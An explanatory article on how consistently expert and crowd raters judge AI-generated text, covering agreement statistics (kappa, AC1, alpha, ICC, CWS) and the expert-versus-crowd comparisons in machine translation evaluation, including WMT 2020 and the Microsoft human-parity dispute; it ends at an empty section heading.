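# Expert and crowd raters of AI-generated text: agreement, stability and conformity

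## What rater consistency means and how it is measured

Rater consistency is the degree to which judgments of the same item agree, whether they come from different people or from the same person at different times. It matters in language technology because researchers use human judgments both to evaluate systems and to train them. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems by scores that people give to their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of chatbot answers, and developers adjust the chatbot toward the answers those people preferred. Inconsistent judgments add random error to both the rankings and the training data.

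Raters of AI-generated text fall into two broad groups, experts and crowd workers. Experts have professional or academic training in the task or the subject, as a translator or a physician does. Crowd workers take small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without training in the subject. Experts cost more, and a common argument for hiring them is that their judgments are more consistent, but whether that is true depends on what "consistent" means.

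### Three meanings of consistency

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same judgment on the same item. Intra-rater agreement, or stability, is the degree to which one rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Conformity is the degree to which a rater agrees with a standard someone else has set, such as an expert's labels or an answer key.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured agreement, stability and conformity in one study. Annotators rated on a five-point scale how similar two responses were in form, in meaning and overall. To measure agreement, the researchers compared annotators who had rated the same pairs. To measure stability, they showed some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. To measure conformity, they mixed in pairs of identical responses, for which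 the right answer was known in advance. Individual annotators were highly stable, but agreement between them on meaning was weak, at 0.329 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators apparently had settled but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

Of agreement, stability and conformity, only stability can be demonstrated with a single rater. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a corpus of medieval Latin documents in which one specialist marked the grammar of every sentence. Legal formulas recur in such documents, so the specialist annotated the same word sequences again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The two rounds matched on 99.30% of parts of speech and 100% of the links between words and their grammatical heads. The paper notes that these figures do not establish that a second annotator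 would have made the same choices, and that repeated formulas are the easiest text to annotate consistently.

A rater can also be more stable on one part of a judgment than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the causal function of each, in runs months apart. In all three myths, the reader divided the text in much the same places each time but named the segments differently. This shows that an expert's labels can change over time, but one reader and three texts are weak evidence about experts in general.

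Measuring conformity requires a third party to compare the raters with. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven trained annotators coded chatbot exchanges on 20 attributes, met in a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and coded a second time. The researchers scored each annotator against labels from three experts and, separately, scored every pair of annotators against each other. Keeping the two scores separate matters because this kind of training can raise both at once, and a rise in conformity is easy to mistake for a rise in the raters' own reliability.

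The three measures are partly linked. Raters who all match an answer key perfectly must also match one another, and a rater who labels the same item differently on repeats cannot agree closely with anybody. When raters fall short of a perfect match, the links are loose. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject, point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They add that experts who have long worked together may agree because they know what the research is for, in which case an outsider with only the written instructions could not reproduce their labels. Similarly, once raters have settled hard cases together, their agreement no longer measures whether independent people would reach the same result.

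### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time, and how often depends on the number of labels and on how evenly the raters use them. Two people tossing coins over a yes-or-no question agree half the time; over three equally likely labels they agree a third of the time. Most agreement coefficients therefore share one formula:

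(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the raters got beyond chance. The denominator is how far they could have got.

Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One rater calls 30 utterances statements and 70 requests, and the other calls 40 statements and 60 requests. If each kept those proportions but assigned the labels at random, both would say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the utterances and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so chance agreement is 54%. The coefficient is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that the raters' agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

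This is Cohen's kappa, which suits two raters who both label every item from a fixed set of categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters. It averages, over all items, the proportion of rater pairs that agree (when two of three raters say "statement", one pair in three agrees). It estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all raters, and assumes that every item has the same number of ratings, though different people may have supplied them.

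Krippendorff's alpha is calculated as 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement). It works with any number of raters, even if some raters skipped some items. The researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 can count far less than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa allows the same choice for two raters. Different weights give different values for the same ratings. Alpha can also be low when raters' scores are usually close. When two annotators rated similarity in meaning for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, their scores were within one point of each other in 81.5% of comparisons, but alpha was only 0.329.

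For scores on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers more often use correlations or the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, James (2026) warns that a correlation does not show whether one rater scores consistently higher than another. If one rater always gives ten points less than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree. This difference does not affect the ranking of systems if every rater scores every system, but it can distort comparisons when different raters score different systems.

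Researchers disagree about how high an agreement coefficient should be. Computational linguists long followed a rule from content analysis, in which values above 0.8 count as good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Klaus Krippendorff, who proposed the rule, later called 0.8 a low standard. A scale popular in medicine is much more lenient, with values from 0.41 to 0.60 counting as "moderate". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art", and James adds that values of different coefficients are not always comparable. A kappa from one task should therefore not be compared with an ICC from another to judge which raters were better.

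### When almost every item gets the same label

Chance correction causes its own problems when one label dominates. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from human-written and AI-generated peer reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists independently judged each of 908 criticisms, and they agreed on whether it was correct in 85.8% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.28, which is poor or fair on most scales, but another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.82, which is almost perfect on the same scales.

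The observed agreement is identical in both calculations, so the gap comes entirely from the estimate of chance agreement. The published figures imply that each scientist called about 89% of the criticisms correct, assuming both used that label at about the same rate. Two people assigning labels at random at that rate would agree 0.89² + 0.11² of the time, or about 80%. Kappa subtracts this 80% from the observed agreement, which leaves at most 20 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. AC1 estimates chance agreement for two labels as 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%. When the labels split evenly, both estimates equal 50% and the coefficients are the same. As one label becomes more common, kappa's estimate rises toward 100% and AC1's falls toward zero.

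Kim and colleagues treat AC1, not kappa, as their main measure, but Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's low value. They argue that reliability means the ability to tell categories apart, so when one label is very common, the only real test is whether raters agree about the rare one. They show that kappa in such cases is close to the share of items given the rare label by one rater that the other rater also gave that label. The last column of the table estimates this share for the peer-review data, under the same assumption of equal label use.

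| Criticisms judged for correctness | Items | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | "Not correct" verdicts shared by the second scientist (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Written by humans | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | 20% |
| Written by AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 54% |

Raw agreement and AC1 are nearly the same for human-written and AI-written criticisms, but kappa is four times as high for the AI-written ones. The last column shows that this difference is real. When one scientist rejected an AI-written criticism, the other usually rejected it too, but this was usually not the case for human-written criticisms. It is therefore fairly safe to use these data to estimate the overall rate of correct criticisms, but riskier to use them to identify which criticisms are wrong, and kappa is the only one of the three statistics that reveals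 this problem.

Artstein gives an extreme example of the same problem. In a text of about 19,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), about 200 belong to passages where a gene is renamed. If two annotators each mark 200 tokens with no overlap, they still agree on 98% of the text. Their kappa is about −0.01, but their AC1, calculated as above, is about 0.98. So AC1 can also mislead, by overstating agreement. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) gives a similar caution about its own AC1 values of 0.82 and 0.89, because some labels were rare and annotators could easily agree that they were absent. The safest practice is to publish the full table of annotators' labels, or at least how often each label occurred.

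### A worked example

A more basic problem than prevalence is that a high coefficient of any kind may reflect agreement on the wrong thing. In an invented example, raters see pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better one. Each pair has one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and the two differ in length. The longer answer is the accurate one in exactly half the pairs, so length does not predict accuracy. Crowd raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is accurate. Experts pick the accurate answer 80% of the time, regardless of length. Raters depart from these tendencies independently of one another.

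Two crowd raters agree when both pick the longer answer (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both pick the shorter one (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so they agree on 82% of pairs. Two experts agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of pairs. A crowd rater and an expert agree 74% of the time when the longer answer is accurate (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% of the time when it is inaccurate (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), for an average of 50%.

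| Raters compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowd raters | 82% | 0.64 |
| Two experts | 68% | 0.36 |
| A crowd rater and an expert | 50% | 0 |

The kappa column assumes that the answers appear in random order, so chance agreement is 50% in every row. Crowd raters still have clearly higher agreement after correcting for chance, but they are right only half the time, as they would be if they guessed. They agree often because they judge length, which is easy to see. Raters who attempt the harder judgment of accuracy make more independent mistakes.

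Suppose a company hires only raters who agree with an expert at least 75% of the time, a threshold researchers have used to hire labelers. A candidate who picks the accurate answer with probability p agrees with the expert with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which reaches 0.75 when p ≈ 0.92. The crowd raters fail, but so does a typical expert, who at 80% accuracy would agree with the examiner on only 68% of pairs. If the test is long enough that luck has little effect, the only people who pass are those who are considerably more accurate than the examiner or happen to share the examiner's mistakes. With real raters, the second group is the greater concern, because candidates from the same laboratory or school of thought may well make the same errors.

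The example so far does not show how stable each expert's choices are. An expert with 80% accuracy who sees the same pairs again will repeat 68% of their choices if their mistakes are random each time, but 100% if the mistakes come from settled misconceptions. Two experts agree on 68% of pairs in either case, as long as their misconceptions differ, so a study can only distinguish the two cases by giving the same person the same items again. Some studies now do this. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave the same score on 82% of judgments for five repeated questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The paper reports this separately from agreement between annotators, which was relatively modest on some dimensions.

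### What averaging can remove

If single raters are noisy, one remedy is to hire several and average them. Suppose each score is the sum of something about the item and an error that is the rater's own. Averaging k raters leaves the variation between items alone and, if the errors are independent, divides the error variance by k. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

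Here r is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variance in one rater's scores that comes from differences between items. If r is 0.2, there are four units of error variance for every unit of variance between items. Averaging the scores of five raters cuts the error variance to 0.8 units and raises reliability to 1 / 1.8, or 0.56. With sixteen raters, reliability would reach 0.8.

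A reliability coefficient for averaged ratings rises with the number of raters, so it is a poor guide to how well individuals agree unless that number is known. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) used nine annotators to check automatic judges of chatbot responses. Their scores correlated at 0.967 on average, and the ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996, which is also what Spearman-Brown predicts from 0.967. These annotators were nearly interchangeable even before their scores were averaged. But nine raters who agreed on very little, with an average correlation of only 0.2, would still reach a respectable 0.69 as a panel.

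Averaging does not touch a bias that the raters share. The formula counts anything that makes all raters score one item above another as a difference between items, whether it is quality or length. Suppose that half of that common variance is quality and half is an irrelevant liking for long answers. One rater with r = 0.2 then correlates with quality at about 0.32, and a panel of five at about 0.53. As the panel grows without limit its reliability approaches 1, while its correlation with quality never gets past 0.71. In the worked example things are worse, because the crowd raters respond to nothing except length. A majority of five of them picks the longer answer in 99% of pairs and is still right in 50%. Five experts voting together are right in 94%, because their mistakes were independent. (That expert panel would also pass the 75% hiring test, with 76.5%. A panel of three would not.)

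*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provides the classic evidence that averaging works in practice. The study collected ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five language tasks that already had expert labels. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for overall positive or negative tone, producing 7,000 labels for two dollars. Six experts had rated the same headlines. A single expert's emotion ratings correlated with those of the other experts at 0.576 on average, and a single worker's correlated with the experts' at 0.417. When workers' ratings were averaged, it took four workers on average to match one expert across all the ratings.

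The number of workers needed to match an expert varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers reached only 0.689, against the expert's 0.711. Either ten were too few, or the workers saw fear in headlines somewhat differently from the experts, in which case adding more would not have helped much. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

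Majority votes also did well on the other tasks. When ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their majority vote matched the reference labels on 89.7% of items, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96%. When workers chose which sense of "president" a passage used, their majority vote differed from the expert label on one of 177 passages. They had voted nine to one against that label, which turned out to be wrong.

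Apart from that one corrected label, Snow and colleagues defined success as matching experts, so their study measures the conformity of pooled crowd labels. They chose short tasks because these seemed natural and learnable for non-experts. Judging a long translation or a medical answer is different work, and the figure of four workers per expert should not be applied to it without a new test. The researchers also trained one simple emotion-prediction program on a single expert's labels and another on a single set of worker labels. The worker-trained program did better on five of the seven ratings. They suggest that each expert had a strong personal bias, while a set of labels from several workers diluted any one person's.

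The study also tested a way to correct for bias. The researchers used a small set of items with expert labels to estimate how often each worker gave each answer when the truth was yes and when it was no, then weighted the worker's votes accordingly. A worker who does no better than chance gets a weight of zero, and one who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, so that their "no" counts toward "yes". Accuracy rose by 4.0 points on the sentence-inference task and by 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. In the worked example, this method would correctly give every crowd rater a weight of zero, but only because it has expert labels to calibrate against. Any error that the experts share carries over into the weights.

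### Stability without discrimination

Researchers often have no trustworthy standard to compare ratings against. They can measure stability instead, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but stability alone doesn't show that ratings are useful. A rater who gives every answer a 3 out of 5 is perfectly stable, but the ratings are useless because they don't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

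The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index closes this loophole. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), which proposed it, argues that an expert judge must do two things: respond differently to different cases, and respond similarly to similar ones. The index divides the first by the second's failure:

CWS = discrimination between items / inconsistency on repeats

For numerical scores, discrimination is the variance between items and inconsistency is the variance between repeated scores of the same item. Each is computed as a mean square, and the index is their ratio, as in the F-ratio of an analysis of variance. Suppose a rater scores four answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and on a second pass 1, 3, 4 and 5. The mean square between answers is 6.125 and the mean square between repeats is 0.125, so the index is 49. Another rater gives 1, 5, 2 and 4, then 4, 2, 3 and 5. This rater also uses the whole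 scale, but the repeated scores differ so much that the index is only 0.73, and pure noise tends to produce a value around 1. For a rater who always gives 3, both quantities are zero, so the index is undefined even though the scores are perfectly consistent.

The CWS index cannot show whether a rater is judging the right quality. A rater who scored answers by word count would discriminate sharply between them, repeat the scores almost perfectly and get a very high CWS. A high CWS is expected of a real expert but does not prove expertise.

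Tests of the CWS index on groups of known expertise have had mixed results. In the two studies in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, the index distinguished experts from non-experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of each of a set of weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, CWS scores were unrelated to flight experience and did not differ significantly between the three groups. CWS scores cannot show whether flight experience does little for this judgment or whether geography students distinguish the scenarios as consistently as pilots while attending to different things.

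## Professional translators and crowd workers on the 2020 WMT translations

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Its evidence was ratings by crowd workers, and much of the debate that followed was about whether such raters could have noticed a difference. This led to several direct comparisons of expert and non-expert raters, including a large one on translations from the 2020 WMT competition. The 2020 systems are now out of date, so their rankings are mainly useful as evidence about the raters.

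### The dispute over human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, considered a machine to have reached human parity if its scores on a test set did not differ significantly from those of human translations of the same text. They hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. To catch careless workers, they mixed in deliberately degraded translations. The workers' scores for the best system did not differ significantly from their scores for the professional translations.

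This definition makes parity easier to reach with worse raters, because a null result can mean either that two translations are equally good or that the raters' scores are too noisy or insensitive to separate them. Degraded translations are only a partial safeguard, because a worker who spots a garbled sentence may still miss a subtle mistranslation.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the evaluation with two professional translators and three bilingual people without translation qualifications, who were language technology researchers, not crowd workers. Each rater read news stories in order and ranked three English versions of every sentence: the professional translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. The table gives the results for 299 sentences from 41 stories originally written in Chinese. TrueSkill turns pairwise wins and losses into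 one score for each translation source, and higher scores are better.

| | Two professionals | Three non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.254 | 0.130 |

Both groups ranked the human translation first, but only the professionals preferred it to Microsoft's by a significant margin. The non-experts' scores are closer together throughout, as one would expect from noisier rankings. But the gap between the human translation and Microsoft's is also smaller as a share of the range between the highest and lowest scores, at 11% for the non-experts and 18% for the professionals.

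The two professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, though their kappa of 0.254 is still low. That figure comes from a single pair, so chance could have affected it considerably. The three pairs of non-experts had kappas of 0.057, 0.135 and 0.195, and the highest of these is closer to the professionals' kappa than to the lowest. A shared background is unlikely to explain the professionals' higher agreement, because one was a native speaker of English and the other of Chinese, while the non-experts shared a native language and an occupation.

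Another explanation of the parity result lies in the test sentences rather than the raters. Half of them were originally in English. WMT's translators had put them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and on these sentences Microsoft's version scored slightly above the human one, though not significantly. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the original crowd scores using only the sentences that had started out in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher. Mixing the two kinds of sentences had hidden a difference that the crowd workers had noticed.

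Raters' judgments also depend on whether they see isolated sentences or whole articles. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professional translators to choose the more accurate of the human and Microsoft translations. For isolated sentences, they chose the machine in 49.5% of judgments and the human in 41.4%, which is not a significant difference. For whole news articles, they chose the human significantly more often, in 52.0% of judgments compared with 37.0% for the machine. Some errors only show across sentences. For example, Microsoft's system called a Hong Kong event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

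Professionals who judged isolated sentences for accuracy thus reached the same verdict as the Microsoft team's crowd workers. They did better on fluency. Native English revisers, who saw no Chinese, preferred the human version even in single sentences. (The researchers had to replace one reviser, who did badly on control items with scrambled words, so professional status does not guarantee attention either.)

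Läubli and colleagues still recommend using professional raters, whole documents and original source texts. They point out that the studies that supported crowd evaluation used older translation systems, and that the conclusions may not hold for better systems. Almost any attentive reader can rank a system that makes gross errors below a good one, but fewer readers can do so as the errors become subtler.

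Some earlier evidence suggested that crowd workers are lenient. Castilho and colleagues (2017) compared them with professional translators in 11 languages, for a project on translating online courses. The crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores for fluency and accuracy than the professionals did, and made very few changes when asked to correct them. To control quality, the project's design, described by Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017), used test questions to check the workers' accuracy and put the correction task first so that the scoring questions could not influence it.

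The lack of corrections is more worrying than the high scores, because it suggests that the workers missed errors or did not bother to fix them. In either case, good and bad translations would end up with similar scores. High scores alone would not distort a ranking if workers were equally generous to every translation.

### Ten translations of every text

By 2019 WMT had begun using only original source texts and showing raters the surrounding document, but in 2020 it still relied on crowd workers to judge translations into English. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had several groups of people judge the translations of that year's news texts again. The texts contained 1,418 segments to translate from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, each one or more sentences long.

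For each language pair, the team selected ten "systems", a term that here includes human translations. English–German had three human translations and seven machine translations, and Chinese–English had two human and eight machine. Linguists made one of the German human translations, labelled Human-P, by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could, changing its words and sentence structures.

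Crowd workers scored the translations from 0 to 6, with 276 on English–German and 70 on Chinese–English. Six professional translators used the same scale. A score of 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 4 meant that most of the meaning survived with few grammar mistakes, 2 meant that significant parts were missing, and 0 meant nonsense. These raters all saw the source text and could scroll through the rest of the document. Six other professionals marked individual errors, so marking errors could not influence anyone's 0–6 scores.

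### How MQM scoring works

The error-marking method is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater highlights each error in a segment, up to the five worst, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader or is prominent in the text. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. A neutral mark records a personal preference. Each error then counts for a fixed number of points:

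| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to list separate errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its points, averaged over the raters. A score of 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. A system's score is the average of its segments' scores.

Suppose a translation contains one misleading word, one awkward phrase and one quotation mark in the wrong style. A rater who marks the word as a major error gives 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. A second rater marks the word as a minor error and gives 2.1. A third overlooks it and gives 1.1. The segment's score is the average, 3.1. The raters agree on the other two errors, so the wide spread in their scores comes entirely from the misleading word.

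The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

### The same scale in different hands

The 0–6 scores allow the most direct comparison because crowd workers and professionals answered the same question about the same translations. The table gives the English–German averages, with ranks in brackets. Lower MQM scores are better.

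| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Human-A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| Human-P | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Tohoku | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| OPPO | 5.03 (6) | 3.79 (5) | 2.25 (5) |
| Tencent | 5.06 (4) | 3.77 (6) | 2.35 (7) |
| eTranslation | 5.02 (7) | 3.68 (7) | 2.33 (6) |
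| Huoshan | 5.00 (8) | 3.65 (8) | 2.45 (8) |
| Online-B | 4.95 (9) | 3.60 (9) | 2.48 (9) |
| Online-A | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

The crowd averages run from 4.85 to 5.31, a range of 0.46 points. The professional averages run from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. Nearly all of the difference comes from the machine translations. Crowd workers and professionals gave Human-B almost the same score, but the crowd scored the machines between 1.16 and 1.53 points higher than the professionals did. Castilho and colleagues had described this leniency, which is strongest where there are more errors to miss.

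The crowd and the professionals differed much less in how they ranked the systems than in the scores they gave. They put 42 of the 45 possible pairs of systems in the same order. All three exceptions are among the four translations that the professionals ranked third to sixth, and two of them involve Human-P, a paraphrased translation that the crowd placed below two machines. Freitag and colleagues take this as a sign that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on that one translation. The preference also may not be limited to crowds, since WMT's own English–German raters, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked Human-P last of the ten.

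For Chinese–English, the crowd's ranking bore little relation to the professionals'. The two groups agreed on 27 of the 44 pairs that the professionals did not score as tied, where random ordering would give about 22. The professionals put the two human translations first, at 4.34 and 4.29, with the machines between 3.89 and 4.03. The crowd put a machine first and the human translations second and seventh. The crowd also spread the machines over a wider range than the professionals did, 0.28 points against 0.14, so crowd workers do not always give similar scores to everything, though the professionals did not share the distinctions they made here.

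The professionals who marked errors and those who gave scores both rated every human translation above every machine translation, in both language pairs. The worst human translation into German had 1.41 error points per segment, and the best machine translation had 2.02. For Chinese–English, the figures were 3.62 and 5.03.

### Other possible explanations

The professionals gave three ratings per segment. Freitag and colleagues initially reported only one from the crowd, then revised the number to three for English–German and left it at one for Chinese–English. Fewer ratings mean more random error, but random error cannot explain why the crowd's English–German averages were so close together. On average it does not change the differences between systems, and it tends to spread their observed averages further apart. The averages move closer together only if the scores depend less on quality,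 for example because raters overlook errors or give most translations a 5 out of habit, and more ratings from the same people would not change that.

Random error better explains some of the disorder in Chinese–English. If one worker's scores for different segments vary by about a point, the difference between two averages of 2,000 ratings is uncertain by about 0.03. Several neighbouring systems in the crowd's ranking were only 0.01 or 0.02 apart, so their order is little better than random. But the top-ranked machine scored 0.08 higher than the second human translation, which is harder to explain by chance.

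The original WMT scores are limited evidence about crowd workers. For Chinese–English, the workers never saw the Chinese. They compared each translation with an English reference translation, so a good translation can lose points for using different words. The only human translation they scored came last of nine, and their overall ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. Hassan and colleagues had already reported that raters are stricter when they compare a translation with a reference than with the source. The poor WMT result therefore combines the effects of the raters and the method, and there is no way to separate them in these data. The 0–6 comparison does not have this problem.

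A more difficult objection is that the MQM scores used as the standard of comparison also came from professionals, with the same training as the professional scorers. If translators share a prejudice, it would appear in both sets of professional ratings and make them seem to confirm each other. The comparison directly measures how closely crowd workers and professional scorers conform to professional opinion.

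The human translations provide a partly independent check on the ratings, because whether a person or a program wrote a text doesn't depend on the raters' judgment. Although the translations were anonymous and in a different random order for each rater, the professionals ranked all five human translations above all fifteen machine translations within their language pairs. They were clearly responding to some real difference. The crowd workers responded to it less in English–German and hardly at all in Chinese–English.

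The check is only partial because a real difference is not necessarily a difference in quality. Translators might recognise and reward the conventions of their own trade. The error marks make this less likely to be the full explanation, because the professionals did not favour human work on every point. They gave the human translations into German more than twice as many error points for added material as the machine translations, and they penalised the human translations from Chinese more for omissions. The human advantage came mostly from mistranslations, for which the machine translations had 4.3 times as many error points as the human ones in English–German and 1.9 times as many in Chinese–English. A third party can check whether a highlighted passage is mistranslated, which is not possible with a score of 4 out of 6.

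An error count on the earlier Microsoft translations supports the same conclusion. A bilingual member of Läubli and colleagues' team examined 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the human ones. The count comes from one person on a team disputing the parity claim, but it does not depend on an overall impression of quality.

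There is good evidence that the professionals were better than the crowd workers at detecting translation errors in these texts. It does not establish that the professionals agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did, because the 2020 comparison includes agreement figures only for professionals.

### Differences between professionals

The six professionals who marked errors in the Chinese–English translations varied widely in how many error points they gave. The mildest averaged 3.50 points per segment, 0.71 times the group's average, and the most severe averaged 6.27, 1.26 times the group's average. The 2.77-point difference between these two raters is larger than the 2.42-point difference between the best human translation and the worst machine system. The English–German raters varied less, from 0.85 to 1.23 times their group's average.

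Freitag and colleagues had each rater judge all ten versions of every assigned document to keep such differences from distorting the ranking.

The professionals also disagreed about the kinds of errors they saw. One Chinese–English rater gave more than three times as many points for fluency errors as another. One English–German rater hardly used the awkward style category, while another used it often and marked fewer accuracy errors. These differences are harder to cancel out, since a rater who is strict only about fluency will favour fluent systems.

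Agreement on single segments depended on the scoring method. When the team sorted the MQM scores into seven bins, average agreement between pairs of professionals was 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English. For the professionals who used the 0–6 scale, the averages were 0.304 and 0.169, and one pair of Chinese–English raters had an agreement of 0.008. Both groups were professional translators judging the same texts, so the most likely reason for the higher MQM agreement is that having to point to errors made their judgments more alike.

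Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, recalculated agreement for the English–German error marks and got a kappa of 0.208 for segments and an alpha of 0.456 for marked spans. The difference between 0.208 and 0.584 probably comes from how finely each calculation divides the scores. With the seven bins, segments with one minor error and segments with one major error fall into the same bin, so two raters who differ by four points can still count as agreeing. Neither number is wrong, because the two calculations define disagreement differently.

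### Steady rankings from unsteady judgments

It may seem odd that professionals who disagree so much about single segments can produce a dependable ranking of systems. The two groups of professionals in the 2020 comparison did just that. For English–German, the 0–6 scores and the MQM scores put 44 of 45 pairs of systems in the same order, and for Chinese–English they differed only over a tie. Yet the two sets of scores for individual segments had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. (The match between the rankings is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the team chose the error weights partly for reproducing the order from the 0–6 scale.)

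The explanation is averaging, but over segments instead of raters. Suppose system A is better than system B by an average of 0.23 MQM points, which was the difference between the two best English–German machine systems. On any one segment, the measured difference also depends on which system made errors there and what the rater noticed. If this variation has a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure), a single comparison favours A only about 52% of the time. Averaging n independent comparisons divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 951 comparisons it falls from 4 to 0.13, and the average favours A about 96% of the time.

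Freitag and colleagues used their data to estimate how many ratings a reliable ranking would need. They simulated smaller rating projects and used Kendall's tau to compare each simulated ranking with the one from the full data. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. They required an average tau of at least 0.9, which for ten systems allows two or three of the 45 pairs to be in the wrong order.

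| Language pair | Ratings needed per system for a tau of 0.9 | Segments in the 2020 test set |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 951 | 1,418 |
| Chinese–English | 3,720 | 2,000 |

Chinese–English needs about four times as many ratings because the systems were harder to tell apart. The number required grows with the square of the ratio of noise to the difference between systems, so doubling the noise or halving the difference quadruples the number. Most of the Chinese–English systems scored within a few hundredths or tenths of a point of their neighbours in the ranking. As translation systems improve and their scores converge, ranking them requires more ratings even if the raters are as good as before.

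These figures assume an efficient design, with one rating per sentence and three consecutive sentences from each document. Spreading the ratings over many documents helps because some documents are difficult for every machine, so ten ratings from one article carry less information than ten from different articles. The simulated projects also used the same sentences for every system, so no system had an advantage from easier text. But at three sentences per document, the design requires 317 documents for English–German and 1,240 for Chinese–English, while the actual test sets had 130 and 155. An organiser with only those documents would have to take more sentences from each and would probably need more ratings.

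A tau of 0.9 measures only how well a smaller sample reproduces the full professional ranking, and more ratings cannot remove a bias that the raters share. More ratings from crowd workers could make the small differences between their English–German averages more certain. But if the workers mark down free translations, more ratings would also make Human-P's low position more certain.

Averages over hundreds of segments don't help someone choose between two translations of one sentence. Professionals making that choice can be nearly as divided as the low segment-level kappa suggests. When Yan and colleagues asked six experts to choose between human and GPT-4 translations of 40 texts, most pairs of experts agreed on only about 60% of the texts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

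## Three grades of rater on English–Russian translations by recent models

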